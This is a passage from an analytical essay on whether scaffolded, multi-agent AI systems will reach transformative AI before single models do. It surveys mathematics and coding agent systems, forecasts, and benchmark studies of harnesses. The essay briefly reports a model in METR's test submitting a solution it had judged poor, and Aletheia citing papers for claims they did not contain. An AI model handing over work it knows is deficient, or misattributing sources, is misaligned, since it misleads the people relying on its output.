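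An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, clearly combines several networks. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, it uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proof steps in Lean. The Lean compiler checks them and returns any errors for the next attempt. AlphaProof, a system trained by reinforcement learning on olympiad problems, can fill in missing pieces. Agents running a third network, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rate the unfinished proofs in a shared pool for plausibility and novelty. The full system solved nine open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. DeepMind later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro with only the compiler could also prove all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

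### Who hands out the work

Cogentic has a scheduler with a defined role, and Sumner's loops had fixed positions for writers and reviewers. Teamwork, a framework in Google's coding product Antigravity, is more flexible. It uses patterns, Google's term for written descriptions of the agents' roles and the standards a result must meet before work continues. Infobae's *Google Antigravity y Gemini 3.7 Flash resuelven problemas de ingeniería* (2026) explains that a pattern contains no program code of its own. The framework interprets the description and determines during the run how many agents to start. People set the goal and accept or reject the final result. Google (2026) reports that Teamwork, using Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

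In one run at Anthropic, a model organised the work itself. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* reports that an employee without specialist training in mathematics asked the model to try to prove a conjecture more than 150 years old. Over a day and a half, the model tried 650 ideas and used 60 sub-agents with different roles. Two of the company's mathematicians then confirmed its results.

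The agents can also divide the work among themselves. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes an experiment in which four agents, all running Gemini 4 Argon, had to defeat Minecraft's final enemy. The researchers assigned no roles. The agents coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory, and settled into jobs such as making tools and gathering food. They won after about 27 hours, 605 deaths and 229 messages, at a cost of $810 or $1,620 depending on the price tier.

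Even in this game, which was a new environment for the models, the agents acted by writing code. They wrote and ran 2,783 short programs that controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a software library, instead of using a keyboard and mouse as a person would.

### The systems compared

The table lists the parts of the best-documented systems. "Models" counts different named models, not copies, and "checker" excludes language models.

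| System | Models | What controls the steps | Checker | Memory | Sensors | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 1 | The model | Any tests it runs | None between tasks | None | User sets the task |
| Codex | 4 | The main model, within limits | Any tests it runs | Notes from past sessions | None | User sets the task |
| Bun port | At least 1 | Loops that Claude wrote and edited on request | Compiler and test suite | Guide and notes in files | None | One engineer, throughout |
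| Cogentic, Cohen–Lenstra | At least 1 | Scheduler | Lean | Ledger of results and dead ends | None | Pagano and the research team |
| Cogentic, factoring | At least 1 | Scheduler | Lean | Ledger of results and dead ends | None | Initial prompt |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full version | 3 | Written search procedure | Lean | Shared pool of unfinished proofs | None | Check at the end |
| Minecraft agents | At least 1 | The agents | The game | Shared memory and chat | None; game library | Goal only |

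A multi-agent system doesn't need many models. The Bun port and the Minecraft team may each have run on a single model, while Codex uses four models even when it has only one main agent.

The table has no column for training inside the loop because too little about it is public. For example, it isn't public whether DeepMind used RL to train Gemini 4 to work as a prover or reviewer in Cogentic.

### Success rates and the choice of problems

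Announcements of new proofs tend to leave out the failed attempts, but we know roughly how many there were for two of DeepMind's systems. In December 2025 the company ran the first version of Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems. One component proposed a solution, a second checked it and a third revised it, and the system could also give up. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that of 200 answers clear enough to grade, 137 were wrong and 6.5% were useful. Web search mostly stopped Aletheia from inventing book titles and authors, but the system sometimes cited real papers for things they didn't contain.

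A few months later, AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, or about 2.5%. This can't be compared directly with Aletheia's higher rate, which is a share of gradable answers only, not of all problems attempted. Lean also rejects wrong proofs automatically, whereas someone had to read Aletheia's 137 wrong answers to identify them. With a reliable checker, a system can be useful even if it fails nearly all the time, as long as attempts are cheap to run. Both rates predate Gemini 4 and are probably too low for newer systems.

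Most of the successes above had such a checker. Bun's old test suite defined what the new program should do, Lean checked whether a proof was valid, and the game showed whether the agents had won. Much of the work that would count towards transformative AI has no such checker. An AI researcher can automatically check that the code for an experiment runs, but not whether the experiment was worth running. More reviewers of the kind used in Cogentic might help with such work, or they might all miss the same mistake.

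People also made some of the choices that no checker could make. Sumner decided to translate Bun as literally as possible and all at once, and DeepMind's team went on from a finite average to the exact one. Pagano saw that a proof about the number 5 contained a method for other primes. A system that automated science in Karnofsky's sense would have to make choices like these itself. In the factoring work, Google's researchers wrote the prompt, and Cogentic then produced a written proof without help.

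## Forecasts of the system's form and the argument that a scaffolded one comes first

Cogentic and the Bun port resemble what Eric Drexler described in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2. Drexler was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Most studies of superintelligence had assumed that an advanced AI would be a kind of mind that chooses its actions to reach a goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) traced this assumption to an idealised model of human decision makers, and proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform.

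Drexler called the alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), where a service is any system that performs a task. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides from the same month, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks that developers can automate piece by piece. In his account, each piece helps them build further services, including better development tools, until there is a service for every human task. In *Reframing superintelligence*, he calls this automation "incremental yet potentially thorough". He summarized the idea as "Automated service development is general intelligence". No single system has to be general, because the generality comes from being able to produce a new service for any new task.

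Agents are optional in this framework. *Comprehensive AI Services*, a short reference entry on the idea, quotes Drexler describing them as "a class of service-providing products". He also called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

The forecast has done better if we count workers than if we count trained networks. People use AI as a very large number of separate workers with separate jobs, and AI companies are automating their own development a piece at a time. But CAIS suggests a great variety of systems, and a few general networks now do most of the work. The 64 instances of Claude in the Bun port, for example, probably came from one training run. Drexler was mainly asking whether there would be one agent with one goal, and we can't infer from the answer how many networks developers would have to train.

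Drexler has kept to this view. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes how strongly he reacts when people talk about "the AI" as though it were a single agent. In a later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he writes that companies are switching from monolithic to orchestrated systems within months, and that this has halved computing costs in some cases. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford research system in which a language model (here meaning only the network at the centre) directs 150 specialised tools.

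### Forecasts after GPT-4

By 2023 forecasters could reason about a real system, GPT-4. One forecast from that year compared language models to a large workforce of experts who are fast and very cheap, but all a bit drunk and only able to work from home. It was mostly about "foundation models", a narrower category than language models in the sense used here, covering only networks that have learned just to imitate human writing. It argued that progress in these networks should slow near the level of the best human writers, since they get their abilities by imitating people. Critics replied that the training text also contains things like the output of statistical programs, and that predicting those well already takes more than human ability.

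According to the same forecast, developers would use scaffolds, further training or, most probably, both to take AI far beyond human level. It would be surprising if the simplest scaffold worked as well as every other one, or if a network that had learned to imitate people happened to be the best one to put inside a scaffold. The forecast's rough guess was that AI would fully automate research in 5 to 15 years.

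Some AI safety researchers expect even more from the scaffold. They think a "language model cognitive architecture", their name for a model with added software for memory and planning, might reach AGI with hardly any improvement to the model itself. Their best early example was JARVIS-1, an agent that played Minecraft with limited success. The Gemini 4 agents that finished the game in 2026 also had a shared memory, but they ran on a far stronger model, so their success doesn't show that the scaffold made the difference.

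This period's most detailed forecast of the system's parts listed about five types of network block, a few dozen classical algorithms, and one or two dozen tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. The blocks included the transformer and Mamba, a newer design that is better at long-term memory. The forecast is more about transformers than about language models, because developers can train a transformer on something other than predicting text.

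A 2025 forecast that described AGI by about 2030 as a serious possibility listed four drivers of progress: larger pretrained models, reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason, more computation for each question, and better scaffolds for agents. Here "language model" includes models trained with reinforcement learning, so the first three drivers could all apply to a language model alone. Only the fourth concerns the system around the model, and it was listed as the most uncertain, partly because there weren't good benchmarks for agents.

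In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo expect deep breakthroughs to come from diverse teams of AI agents. They conclude that the future of "transformative transformer-based AI" is "fundamentally many, not one". Like the 2023 parts list, their claim specifies the type of network but not the data it was trained on.

None of these forecasts gives a probability that the first transformative AI will be a scaffolded system. Forecasters more often ask when "the" first AGI will arrive, and Singer and Garzino Demo read that wording as assuming that AGI will be a single model.

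### What 76% of researchers doubted

The closest thing to a numerical forecast is a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) conducted for a report on the future of the field. Two thirds of the respondents were mainly at universities, and about a fifth were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

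News reports changed the survey's wording. The Decoder's headline was about researchers' doubts that language models would achieve AGI. Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, wrote that most of the researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough. These claims differ, because deep learning includes networks that control robots or predict the shapes of proteins, and neither quite matches the survey question. By early 2025 "current approaches" already included models with tools and reinforcement learning, so a sceptical answer could have covered scaffolded systems too. The question was also about scaling up, so someone who expected AGI to come from better scaffolds around models of the present size could also have answered "very unlikely". The 76% therefore can't be used as a probability for either form.

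The survey also asked what share of the techniques in an AI with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind a proof checker uses. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three quarters or more. Only a little over 55% of the respondents took the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% is roughly 160 people. The meaning of "half" is also unclear, because the symbolic checker in a theorem-proving system might contain most of the hand-written code but do very little of the computation.

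Francesca Rossi, who led the panel behind the report, thinks that if AGI ever arrives, it won't be through deep learning alone. In an example she gave Brodsky, a language model generates an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. AlphaProof Nexus, with its Lean compiler, is already a system of this kind.

Opinion on teams of models was more divided. In the survey's section on agents, 51.5% of respondents considered systems of several language-model agents essential for "sustainable AI", which is not the same as AGI. The AAAI panel warned that turning language models into agents could lead to needlessly complex designs that need a lot of computation. All these people gave their views before any of the 2026 systems existed, and some may have changed their minds since.

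### The argument in four premises

The main case for expecting a scaffolded system first goes as follows:

1. Language models already have most of the component skills that transformative AI needs.
2. Software outside the network can supply what they lack, such as memory, long plans and checking.
3. Supplying it from outside is quicker than training it in.
4. Developers will use whatever first crosses the bar.

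A weak version of the conclusion, that a scaffolded system comes first by any margin, needs hardly any of these premises. A developer can remove a scaffold that makes things worse, so the best available system is never worse than the same model in a plain loop. Suppose models gain *g* points a year on some scale of ability, and the best scaffold adds *s* points. The scaffolded system then reaches any given score *s*/*g* years before the model alone. If models gain 20 points a year, a scaffold that adds 5 points puts the system three months ahead, and one that adds 40 puts it two years ahead. Any gain above zero is enough for the scaffolded system to come first, but a forecaster will care whether the lead is weeks or years, and that depends on how true the premises are.

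Models now have most of the component skills in software and mathematics. They write code, find faults in it and prove theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove. But their abilities are uneven. Rossi pointed out that some models could solve olympiad problems and still fail at simple arithmetic. A scaffold can easily fill a gap like that by passing the arithmetic to a calculator.

A scaffold would have more trouble making up for a kind of thought that the model can't produce at all, because no arrangement of calls to a model will help if it never comes up with the right idea. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss a supposed example from Felin and Holweg, two critics of language models, who argue that an AI trained on everything written about powered flight by the late nineteenth century would have concluded that it was impossible. At about that time, the *New York Times* estimated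 that it would take one million to ten million years. But the example only shows that the AI's most probable prediction would have been wrong. A scaffold could ask the same model for a hundred improbable designs and test them, and this would work if at least one was good.

Checking is the easiest missing part to quantify. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time. If a scaffold checks every step and allows up to three attempts at each, the success rate rises to 98%, assuming the checker is perfect and the attempts are independent. If the checker misses half of the wrong steps, the rate rises only to 34%. This is why systems that use Lean or a good test suite have done so well, and why their record may not carry over to work with poorer checks.

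In principle, outside software could supply anything the model lacks, since a programmer could write a complete conventional AI program as the scaffold and barely call the model. So the premise is only useful where people know how to write the missing part. They know how to write software that stores notes, runs tests and repeats failed steps. If a judgement is beyond any such program, the scaffold has to pass it back to a model or a person.

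Singer and Garzino Demo think that teams also protect against settling on an answer too early. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and nearly everyone dropped the idea. A few people kept working on it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. If all the researchers had thought alike, the idea might have disappeared. The paper also relies on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual solvers. Members of the varied group get stuck in different places, so one can often continue where another has stopped.

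All of this requires agents that really differ. Human researchers differ in education and career, but two copies of one model with different prompts may share nearly all their blind spots. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that current multi-agent systems lack the diversity they want. If they are right, the first transformative AI may need several different networks, which is a stronger claim than saying it will need a scaffold.

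The main advantage of working outside the network is speed. Sumner could change the instructions to his reviewers and see the result within hours, while training a large new model takes months and only a few companies can afford it. Anyone with access to a model can try out a scaffold, which means many more people are looking for improvements. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that what small companies learn from building such systems could lead to later advances in the models themselves. An ability might then appear first in a scaffold and later move into the network, which is the usual reply to the argument that a scaffolded system will come first.

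Some abilities have come from training rather than scaffolding. Until 2024, language models could rarely sustain a long chain of reasoning, because their mistakes accumulated. OpenAI's o1 model was much better at this, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Developers can quickly add notes and retries around a model, but making the individual steps more reliable has mostly taken training.

Developers might not use the first system that works. Transformative AI has to change the world, and a system that passes every test might still be too slow or expensive for most of the work, so its developer might wait six months for a cheaper model that needs less help. Singer and Garzino Demo also describe commercial pressure in favour of single models. Companies announce models one at a time, benchmarks rank them one at a time, and a top position attracts investors and customers. Teams of models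 could therefore get less attention than they deserve. This pressure hasn't kept scaffolds out of products, though, since most of the coding agents in Rombaut's comparison use more than one model.

### A theorem about specialists

Liao and colleagues try to prove that systems of several agents have an advantage that doesn't depend on what today's products look like. They compare one model that learns *K* different tasks against a system of *K* specialists and a router that sends each input to the right specialist.

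Describing an arbitrary input takes *D* numbers, where *D* is its number of dimensions. The inputs for any one task vary less and need only *d* numbers. For example, a photograph may have a million pixel values, but photographs of one face differ mainly in a few ways, such as angle and lighting.

More dimensions require more examples. To have an example at every tenth of the way along a line, we need about 10. For a square we need 100, and for a cube with *D* dimensions 10^*D*. Turned around, this means that with *N* examples spread through the space, the nearest one to a new input is at a distance of roughly *N*^(−1/*D*). If the right answer changes smoothly from one input to the next, the error shrinks at about the same rate. Liao and colleagues therefore arrive at these two errors:

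- one learner: *N*^(−1/*D*)
- routed specialists: *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

Since *d* is much smaller than *D*, the specialists' error falls faster as *N* grows, and with enough data they must win. The formulas leave out constants, so any numbers are only illustrations. Take 100 tasks, with *D* = 100 and *d* = 10:

| | *N* = 10^12 | *N* = 1.7 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| One learner | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Specialists, errors summed | 6.3 | 0.60 |
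| Specialists, errors averaged | 0.063 | 0.006 |

Under the formula, with a trillion examples, the specialists do about 8 times worse than the single learner. They break even only near 10^22 examples. The imaginary trillion-parameter model from the first section learned from 20 trillion tokens. Even if every token counted as an example, breaking even would take about 800 million times as much text.

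The factor *K* appears because Liao and colleagues add up the errors of all the specialists. This seems to overstate the specialists' error. Each input goes to just one specialist, so the expected error is an average weighted by how often each task comes up. Liao and colleagues use such weights when they calculate the single model's loss. Averaging immediately puts the specialists ahead by a factor of 12. If we also account for each specialist seeing only a hundredth of the data, their average error becomes 0.10, which is still less than a seventh of the single model's.

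### Can one learner find the structure by itself?

The specialists' advantage depends on what the single learner can work out from its data. The paper's formula for this advantage applies "in the absence of structural assumptions". The specialists start with the tasks already separated, while the single learner has to cover the whole *D*-dimensional space, including the regions where no real input occurs.

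A very simple learner is a counterexample to this. It stores all *N* examples and answers each new input by copying the answer to the most similar one. It isn't told that there are 100 tasks, but the examples of each task lie close to one another on a 10-dimensional surface, so the nearest example will usually be on the right surface, at a distance of about (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*). Its error is then about 0.10, the same as the specialists'. It will make mistakes where the surfaces of two tasks nearly touch, but those inputs would be difficult for a router too.

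Liao and colleagues defend their formula in an appendix. They argue that a large language model is flexible enough to count as a method that learns purely from data, so the known lower limit on such methods' error applies to it. But the copying method also learns purely from data, and it avoids the limit. The limit applies to the hardest smooth function on the full space, and their own description of real tasks rules out such functions.

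Another of the paper's arguments against the single model is the Average Trap. For example, a network might have one parameter, whose best value is 0 for one task and 2 for another, with the loss on each task equal to half the squared distance from its best value. A specialist can reach a loss of zero, but a single network has to compromise at 1, with a loss of ½ on both tasks. According to the paper, this penalty grows as the tasks become more numerous and varied, until it dominates at the breadth AGI would need.

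A network with billions of parameters can avoid much of this compromise, because it can use different parameters for different tasks. The comparison is also fair only if the single network has as many parameters as all the specialists combined. In the routing theorem, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit every training example exactly, so it doesn't have to accept a higher training loss on one task to get a lower one on another.

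Tasks also have a lot in common, since a model that learns algebra for physics can use it in economics. Liao and colleagues represent this with an overlap parameter *γ* between 0 and 1, and say that the specialists' advantage shrinks gracefully as *γ* rises. In the example with summed errors and no overlap, specialists need less data than one learner if the target error is below 0.6. At *γ* = 0.9, the target error has to be below 0.006 for specialists to need less data, and at *γ* = 1 the system becomes a single model.

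### The router and the experts

The theorem also assumes that the router almost never sends an input to the wrong specialist. For a neural router, Liao and colleagues estimate that the error rate grows with √(*K*/*M*), where *K* is the number of specialists and *M* is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, 100 specialists and 10,000 examples give an error rate of 10%. In their model, a specialist does poorly on another's inputs, so with 100 specialists each mistake adds 90% of the maximum loss. If that maximum is 1, routing mistakes add 0.09 to the error, more than the 0.063 from the specialists themselves in the table.

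A million examples would reduce the routing error to 1%. Liao and colleagues don't expect getting that many to be an obstacle, because agents can act in the world and collect as much feedback as they need. But a specialist's failure doesn't show which specialist would have been best. To find out, the system would have to try the others, and in scientific research one attempt might take weeks.

They then derive that an intermediate number of specialists is best. But as written, both parts of their formula grow with *K* when *d* is fixed, so the best number would be one. Their result would require *d* to fall as the tasks get narrower, which the formula doesn't include.

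One alternative view they answer is that scaling one model is enough. They accept that scaling works, but reply that its returns are diminishing and that few researchers are fully satisfied with any single model, even for coding. This is a fair complaint about today's models, but it doesn't show that a system of agents would reach AGI sooner than a better model.

In their reply on mixture-of-experts networks, Liao and colleagues agree that these networks correspond to the routing in the theorem, and they cite the networks' success as evidence for the theorem. They say agents go further because each has its own parameters and can reason in several steps, use tools and try again, and because developers can connect agents in any pattern. Those may be real advantages, but the routing theorem doesn't depend on any of them. It favours specialisation, whether that is inside a single network, as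 in mixture-of-experts, or in the software around it.

The theorem also does not apply to copies of one network, such as those the Bun port probably used, because under its definitions they are a single learner.

For agents that pass work to one another, Liao and colleagues replace *K* with a factor *C*(*G*), which measures how much each agent's mistakes affect the final result. In a chain of 20 agents, *C*(*G*) is about 2 if each agent halves the errors it receives, and about 6,600 if each increases them by half. Under the theorem, more data leads to faster progress whenever *C*(*G*) is finite, as it is in both cases. The paper recommends placing critics after long chains and votes before important decisions, so that errors shrink along the way. It attributes the frequent failures of multi-agent systems to poor arrangement of the agents, but it doesn't measure *C*(*G*) for any real system.

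## How much scaffolds and teams of models add in tests

In the formula *s*/*g* for a scaffolded system's lead, *s* is the number of points the best scaffold adds to a model's score. Researchers can estimate it by running one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. Their results range from no measurable difference to more than 40 points out of 100, and some scaffolds lower the score.

### Claude Code and Codex against general scaffolds

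METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR usually runs models in one of two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. In Triframe, one sub-agent gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out the highest-rated action.

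Some readers doubted METR's results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into making Claude Code and Codex good at programming. In February 2026, METR therefore compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

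These percentages are the share of bootstrap samples in which one scaffold had a longer time horizon than the other, not success rates. Each bootstrap sample imitates a repeat of the experiment. A computer draws results at random from the real ones, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both time horizons. If one scaffold leads in nearly every sample, its lead probably doesn't depend on which tasks happened to be in the test. Claude Code's 50.7% is about the same as a coin toss. Triframe beat Codex in roughly 85% of samples, which is weak evidence that Triframe is better, since researchers usually want at least 95%.

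Only the Claude Code result supports using a simpler scaffold. Claude Code is more elaborate than ReAct, since it can start sub-agents to search code or plan, but it gave Opus 4.5 no measurable advantage. In the Codex comparison, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, was the more elaborate one, since Codex is close to a plain loop. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger of the two general scaffolds for its model.

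The test may have been somewhat unfair to the products, because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens and the time horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens doesn't seem to have been the problem. GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might have done better, though METR doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

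### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks for agents. Its public leaderboard lists combinations of models and harnesses. *How good is your harness?* uses a statistical method to separate their effects on the scores. It finds that choosing the best harness raises the score about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that analyses the same leaderboard, concludes that harnesses alone can't account for the scores, because the model still has to be good at planning, coding and debugging. The two findings are compatible, because the first also shows that the choice of model matters.

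How much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness depends on which models and harnesses are compared. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for better harness code, and reports results for a weak and a strong model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 29.8% in mini-swe-agent (a plain loop), 35.5% in Goose and 37.6% in the harness from the search. The strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 74.7% in the best hand-written harness with fully public code and 76.4% in the harness from the search. Moving Haiku from the plain loop to its best harness therefore raised its score by about 8 points, while switching from Haiku to Opus, both in harnesses from the search, added about 39. Another harness, ForgeCode, reached 81.8% with Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard, but the Meta-Harness team couldn't reproduce this score from ForgeCode's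 public code.

The answer is reversed for three models of similar strength. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran them in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real faults in software projects. The minimal harness doesn't shorten the context or retry after a tool fails. The improved one does both, and the full one also checks every step, detects when the agent is repeating itself and can return to an earlier state. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

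| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In an experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. GPT-5.4 scored highest in the minimal harness and GLM-5.1 in the full one. The researchers calculate that the harness accounts for 7.8 times as much variance as the model, but variance squares the differences, so the ratio in points is nearer to 3. They chose models that a coding leaderboard ranked close together, so little difference between them was to be expected. The experiment limited steps but not tokens, and the full harness's extra checks presumably used more inference compute.

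Harnesses don't have a stable ranking either. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four general harnesses with four main models on tasks such as repairing code, using online services and managing several days of office work. Its 52,168 runs include some additional settings. The best harness changed with the model and the benchmark, though OpenCode did best overall. The harness with the most successful runs was not always the one whose runs most often ended normally, because an agent can finish cleanly with a wrong answer or complete the task and then crash. Using more tokens didn't reliably give better results, partly because some agents kept repeating actions that had already failed.

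### The same score at a different cost

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, looked at costs as well as scores. They used data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many of its models in more than one scaffold. Most benchmarks have a specialist scaffold and a generalist one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year, so they equate this saving with roughly two years of progress in models.

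Their more general claim is that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance for a given price than models do. It comes from a regression, a method that finds the formula that best fits a set of data:

logit(score) = benchmark effect + *b* × log(cost) + model effect *or* scaffold effect

The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, where they are harder to achieve. An improvement from 94% to 95% raises the logit by 0.19, while one from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.04. The benchmark effect accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others, and *b* is the typical benefit of spending more.

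Gundlach and colleagues first fitted the formula without its last term. Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation. They then added a separate effect for either each model or each scaffold, and the scaffold effects improved the fit more. They included the benchmark effect first because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold for an easy benchmark would otherwise have looked good because its tasks were easy.

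The layout of the data probably still favours scaffolds over models. The regression can fit a specialist scaffold's effect to the one benchmark where it appears, but it gives each model a single effect across all eight. If a model is good at scientific programming and bad at using websites, a single effect can't capture both. Holding cost constant also hides part of the models' influence, because stronger models usually cost more.

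The baseline matters even more. Most of the comparisons are with HAL's generalist scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues note that their results depend on that choice. They write that many of the scaffolds would look spectacular against a baseline with no tools. The scaffolds would presumably look less impressive against a better generalist. The specialist scaffolds may also be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they would do worse on other tasks.

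Some scaffolds helped every model, while others helped only some. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, a specialist research scaffold improved some models and made others worse. When the scaffold changed, two models picked at random stayed in the same order only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On another benchmark, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, possibly because Anthropic can train the models and develop the scaffold together.

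In a smaller experiment, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a large difference in cost but little difference in success. It tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% of the tasks, and OpenCode and OpenHands each solved 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38% and the other two each solved 46%. The largest gap is 8 points, or four tasks, and chance could account for most of the differences. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer successes, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

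OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, roughly 1.1 million against 28,000 with Qwen. OpenCode took about 22 turns per task and Goose about 18, which explains very little of the gap. The totals imply about 750 tokens a turn for Goose and 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent that resends its growing prompt every turn would normally need far more than 750, so Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one likely cause but consider the 40-fold ratio robust. It seems safer to conclude that harnesses with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens, without settling on an exact factor.

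### Adding planning, memory and review

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether the structure of a scaffold matters by running five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with up to three attempts at each. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then received the plan in a fresh prompt and carried it out.

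The choice of scaffold had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out attempts that failed because of a software error affecting Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by at most 6 points across the three scaffolds.

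The scaffolds behind the 28 points differed in their tools as well as in planning. The ReAct loop had to operate a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds could call a search tool and had a text editor. The ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls on the harder questions, against 9 and 6 for the others, perhaps because browsing takes several actions to do the work of one search. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, and for Opus 4.7 their estimated advantages over ReAct were nearly equal. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning turned off, so a written plan may have replaced thinking the model would otherwise have done itself.

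Extra parts can also interfere with one another. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) wrote five common scaffold parts (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) as separate blocks of instructions in the prompt. Liu tested all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several places. HotpotQA scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words match the correct answer. Over ten repeats, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and all five parts together averaged 0.177.

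The best combination depended on the task. On school mathematics problems, the same model scored 43% with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but only 24% with all five parts and 22% with tools alone. The best combination also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tools raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama from 0.369 to 0.441, but using all five parts lowered it to 0.372. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with tools alone (0.396) as with all five parts (0.398).

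Liu emphasises that in every setting some smaller combination did at least as well as the full set. We should expect this even if the parts never interfered, because the best of 31 noisy scores will usually beat any particular score. The result for the 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA is more reliable, since tools alone came out ahead in eight of the ten repeats. But the agents could take only four steps of at most 256 new tokens each, so a memory couldn't do much for them, and an instruction to keep notes is far less than the stored ledger that Cogentic uses.

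### When teams help

A team of agents is a more elaborate scaffold, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, carried out the broadest controlled test of teams. The latest version covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organising the work on six benchmarks. Besides a single agent, there were four kinds of team:

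- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out parts of the task and combines the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also exchange messages directly.

The researchers gave every configuration the same tools and prompts, and matched the total amount of reasoning, at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so that a team couldn't do better just by reasoning more. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the relative change from using the best and worst kinds of team.

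| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81%, centralized | +57%, independent |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6%, decentralized | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2%, independent | −19%, centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −2%, hybrid | −15%, independent |
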